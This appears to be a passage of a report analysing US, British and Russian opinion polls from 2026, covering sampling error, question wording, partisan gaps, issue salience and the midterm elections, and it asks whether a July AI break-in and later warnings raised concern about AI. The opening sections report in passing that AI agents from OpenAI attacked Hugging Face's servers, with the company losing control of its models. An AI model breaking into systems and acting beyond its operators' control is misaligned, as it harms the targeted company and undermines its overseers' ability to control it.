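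Daily figures from July might help show what concerned members of Congress, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it. If attention in Congress rose only after the second announcement, the attack itself was probably not members' main concern. They may have cared more that a leading American company was responsible, or that it had lost control of its own models. Comparing the words they used after each announcement could help show which.

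## Opinion polls before and after the 2026 incidents

Most of the polls that seem to show how Americans reacted to the July break-in date from the second half of September. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the dangers of AI and the head of his company had called for slower progress, so these polls measure the response to all of these events together. A question asked in the same words before and after July would be more useful. Such questions are scarce because, as Our World in Data points out, most surveys about AI measure opinion on only one date.

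### Questions that pollsters repeated

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos began asking Americans about AI's effect on society in March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in September, 39% thought the effect was negative, up from 36% in August. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) covers 2021 to June 2026, so it provides only a baseline.

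| Pollster | Question and answer | Earlier result | Latest result | Latest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI's effect on society is negative | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (17–20 September 2026) | 1,277 US adults |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Almost the same (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | US adults |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | US liberals |
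| YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | US conservatives |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | US adults |

Pew finished interviewing for its comparison of the parties on 28 June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It published the results on 16 September, in the middle of the debate about slowing AI down, so readers could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to that debate. The largest change in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. That is a far bigger change than any that Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac found in 2026.

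OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in on 21 July, so people who answered the Reuters/Ipsos poll in August could already have heard about it. The change between August and September is therefore a better indication of the effect of the September warnings than of the break-in.

### Sampling error in a three-point rise

Even as a test of the warnings, a rise from 36% to 39% is weak evidence. Two polls of different people will usually give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. If the August sample was the same size as the September one, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

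1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or roughly 4 percentage points

The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, a difference of 3 points or more would occur about 12% of the time.

The real margin is probably a little wider, because pollsters give some people's answers more weight than others' to make the sample match the population. In a survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), weighting raised the margin of error for a single result from about 2.7 points to about 3.5. If weighting had the same effect on the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the margin for the change would be almost 5 points.

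September's figure was also the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question, but this is weak evidence of a change in opinion. If they asked it once a month from March and opinion never changed, September would still have had a one in seven chance of being the highest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point rise, they would need about 4,100 people in each poll, even before allowing for weighting.

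Quinnipiac's comparison is better in one respect, because its March poll came before the break-in and its September poll came after both the break-in and the warnings. The lack of change suggests that these events had little effect on people's general opinion of AI. But the question was about their own day-to-day lives, so the hypothetical programmer who raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe could have given the same answer both times.

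### Concern about extinction before July

YouGov, an online polling company, has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. About 43% of the 1,989 adults who answered in November 2023 were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov (2023)). A year later the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this seven-point fall. YouGov later reported that concern had risen since March 2025. Both changes occurred without anything like the July break-in, so a rise of a few points after an incident would not be enough to show that the incident caused it.

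Opinion has also divided along ideological lines, which the national figures don't show. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, but by September 2026 concern was 17 points higher among liberals. Much of this gap had probably opened before July, because Pew Research Center found a very similar shift on its more general question before the incidents became public. Among liberal Democrats, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, while it fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. In March 2026, YouGov also found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans (46% to 37%) to worry that some technology would end the human race.

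Conservatives might still have reacted to the incidents, despite the steady figure. Their concern about extinction could have fallen between 2023 and June 2026, as conservative Republicans' general concern about AI did, and then risen back to 44% by September. Two readings three years apart are not enough to tell whether that happened.

Partisan politics and concern about the environment could have widened the gap without changing anyone's view of AGI. Trump supports fast AI development, which gives his opponents a reason to dislike it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with only about 4 in 10 Republicans. People who dislike AI because of its data centres may also answer more pessimistically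 when asked about extinction, much as residents near the Tianwan nuclear plant rated its benefits lower after Fukushima.

In Britain, 75% of 1,287 adults told YouGov in December 2025 they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026, found that worry had grown, but it presented the results as a response to that week's warnings about AI, not to the July break-in.

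### How wording changes the answer

The highest and lowest figures for fear of extinction in 2026 differ by more than 50 points, mostly because pollsters asked about different things. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat concerned). In Politico's poll, a widely reported 63% believed AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks this figure down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine The Argument thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

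| Poll | Answer | Share | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | September |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | 13–15 September |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | March |
| The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | 29 May–3 June |
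| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 13–15 September |

The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% measure different beliefs, so the gap between them doesn't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer. People who think the chance is 2%, or who expect humans to deal with the threat, can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" humanity without calling extinction likely. The British poll from December 2025, long before the break-in, used similarly cautious wording and got a similar result to Quinnipiac's. Britons are not Americans, so this is only suggestive, but it shows that three-quarters of people can express concern in a poll without an incident to prompt them.

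The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because some people will answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how bad it would be. An engineer who puts the chance at 1% and has two small children might say she is very concerned. Her neighbour might put it at 20% but think there is nothing he can do about it, and so say he is not concerned.

The order of the questions seems to matter less. After critics complained about one of its first polls on AI and extinction, YouGov ran another in 2023 with 1,000 American adult citizens. This time it did not ask beforehand whether AI would become more intelligent than humans, and it moved a question about pausing AI research to after the one on extinction. It also began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause. The results were about the same. This makes it less likely that the preceding questions in the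 first poll had frightened people into their answers, but the word "concerned" is still ambiguous.

The size of the political gap also depends on wording. In The Blaze's figures, a total of 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the same share on each side thought destruction almost certain. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covers every kind of risk, including risks to jobs and the environment, where the parties may disagree more than they do about extinction.

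#### Misuse or autonomous agents

Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of the September questions, this is the most relevant to the July break-in, because it separates AI used as a weapon from AI that acts against people's wishes. After two months of headlines about "rogue" AI, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents.

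Respondents could choose only one answer, so many of those who picked misuse may have been almost as worried about agents. There is no earlier result to compare the 33% with, so it could be a large increase or no increase. The answers do show that not all of the 73% who were concerned about human survival were thinking of AI that escapes control. Some probably imagined a dictator or a terrorist with a powerful model.

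#### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Support for restricting AI development varies with the options a poll offers. Politico's respondents favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI over continuing it by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who would otherwise accept a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

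Both sides can cite a genuine figure, as they could after Three Mile Island, because 77% of Americans want companies to slow down or stop, but only 30% want them to stop.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press–NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. These questions reveal little because they are so easy to agree with. Hardly anyone would argue that AI should escape human control, whether or not they thought it could. The 64% who said AI was developing too fast are more informative, because they could have said "about right", as 27% did. Even so, the figure doesn't show what worried them, since someone who fears losing their job and someone who fears extinction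 would both have said "too fast".

Questions that mention a trade-off are even more useful. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These answers suggest that most people support regulation even when reminded of a possible downside. But a slower AI industry is an abstract downside, and people might answer differently if told what they would personally lose.

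### Did the incidents raise existential concern?

It is very hard to attribute the concern found in the September polls to the July break-in because of when the polls were taken. Politico's pollster began interviewing on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac's announcement refers to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could mean the incidents, the warnings or both.

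Pollsters also tend to start asking about extinction once it is in the news, so their first reading often comes after the event they would like to study. Two surveys could help fill this gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also answered in February and March. From 1 to 19 July, Gallup (2026) asked Americans about the country's most important problem. Both surveys finished two days before OpenAI revealed its role in the break-in at Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had already announced that an AI had attacked it. If Annenberg asks the same people the same questions about AI again, it will have a panel that spans the break-in.

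Even a panel would have to account for other causes of changes in opinion. Worry about jobs was growing before July. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share of employed people who worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The midterm election campaign then brought months of arguments about data centres. Either could make people more negative about AI in general, and perhaps more willing to say that it might end badly for everyone.

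Separating the break-in from the September warnings may also be slightly artificial. Coxon and Amodei were warning a public that had just heard about AI agents attacking a real company, which may have made their warnings easier to believe. If so, the warnings' effect was partly due to the break-in, and a poll from August would miss that part. An experiment could test this by giving some people a report of the break-in before they read Amodei's essay, and others a report on an unrelated subject.

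The incidents probably did not change Americans' overall opinion of AI much, since Quinnipiac found almost the same result in March and September. They may have made more people, especially liberals, fear extinction, but the increase among liberals could equally have happened before July or come from the warnings. The claim that the incidents caused a surge of existential concern is therefore unproven. It would be much stronger if a poll from late July or August showed much more concern than a June poll with the same wording.

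### Salience

People who believe a catastrophe is likely do not necessarily treat it as a priority. In The Argument's survey, which came before the break-in, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly, so only about 2% did both. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, which means they were hardly more likely than voters as a whole to consider AI a top issue.

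Perhaps these people think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. They may also have agreed with the statement without much thought. Each explanation has a different implication for campaigners. For example, someone who thinks prevention is impossible needs to see a credible policy more than another frightening incident.

#### The most important problem

Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, so AI appears only if someone thinks of it. *Most Important Problem* reports that the share who named an economic problem rose from 28% in July to 38% in August, the month after OpenAI's announcement, then fell to 31% in September. Worry about the economy was growing when the break-in might have attracted attention.

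British adults also had more immediate worries before the break-in. When the Office for National Statistics (2026) asked them in June about important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service and 70% the economy. Their worries about AI were practical too, with 81% saying it made fake information hard to spot, 77% that it could lead to the use of personal data without consent, and 63% that it increased the chance of cybercrime. An AI that breaks into a company's servers fits the worry about cybercrime quite well, so some Britons may have seen the July attack as a new form of it rather than as a sign of what AGI would do.

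Google search data could show attention day by day, which monthly polls cannot, but the data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected stop in September 2025, before any of these incidents.

#### The midterm elections

Few voters said AI had driven their vote in the American elections of 3 November. It came last, at 1%, in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican research firm, according to Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). In the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

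Cygnal's 1% and the higher figures in an NBC News exit poll could both be right, since an issue can matter to a voter without being the main reason for their choice. In the NBC poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But voters in a poll like this can call several issues crucial, and 23% is fairly low compared with two results from the AP Voter Poll. More than half of voters in that poll said government corruption was crucial, and only slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, as Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports.

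NBC also asked about data centres, though views on them are not the same as views on AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and defeating 13 that would have supported them. This is the strongest evidence in 2026 that Americans will vote for restrictions on the AI industry, but most of their reasons for opposing data centres have little to do with AGI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked to explain their view in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

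Fear of AI may still have contributed to the opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. It is hard to say which opinion came first. People who fear AI may object to the buildings that run it, but people angry about their electricity bills may also come to think worse of AI.

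Voters in these elections resembled the dentist in the earlier example, who wanted a new law without believing in human extinction. Most did not treat AI as a priority, but they were willing to restrict the industry when a ballot made that easy. A candidate who talked only about loss of control might have done worse than one who talked about water and electricity, although no poll tested this directly.

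### Whether concern lasted

The November polls are a poor test of whether concern lasted, because they mostly asked new questions. CBS's exit poll found that most voters saw AI as doing more harm than good, which is close to the 53% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll. Many adults do not vote, so the two samples differ, but the results show no sign of a sharp recovery in AI's reputation. This is only weak evidence that the incidents had a lasting effect, because Quinnipiac had found nearly the same level in March, before they happened.

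A Russian survey of 1,800 adults on 3–6 November included a direct question about AI escaping human control. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% considered such fears definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified and 31% exaggerated. Older people were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. Concern about control was therefore widespread outside the United States almost four months after the July break-in. Without an earlier Russian figure, we can't tell whether the incidents contributed to it.

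Researchers could use Gallup's monthly polls to test Downs's theory over six months, until January 2027, or longer if the incidents after July count as comparable. Existential concern needs a separate test. The simplest would be for Quinnipiac to repeat its question about human survival, preferably in a month when AI is not in the headlines.

Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), published in November, reports that two fears about AI made the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. About 52% of Americans were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third, and about 50% feared that it would harm the economy. But researchers interviewed the 1,221 participants on 7–21 April, three months before the break-in, so the results don't show whether concern lasted until November. The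 two fears were new to the list partly because researchers had never asked about them before.

Chapman's survey is more useful for a later comparison because it was conducted early. If the university asks the same questions in April 2027, about nine months after the break-in, it will have results from before and after all the major incidents of 2026. These results will cover only politics and the economy, though. Chapman could add a question about losing control of AI, but it would have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones.
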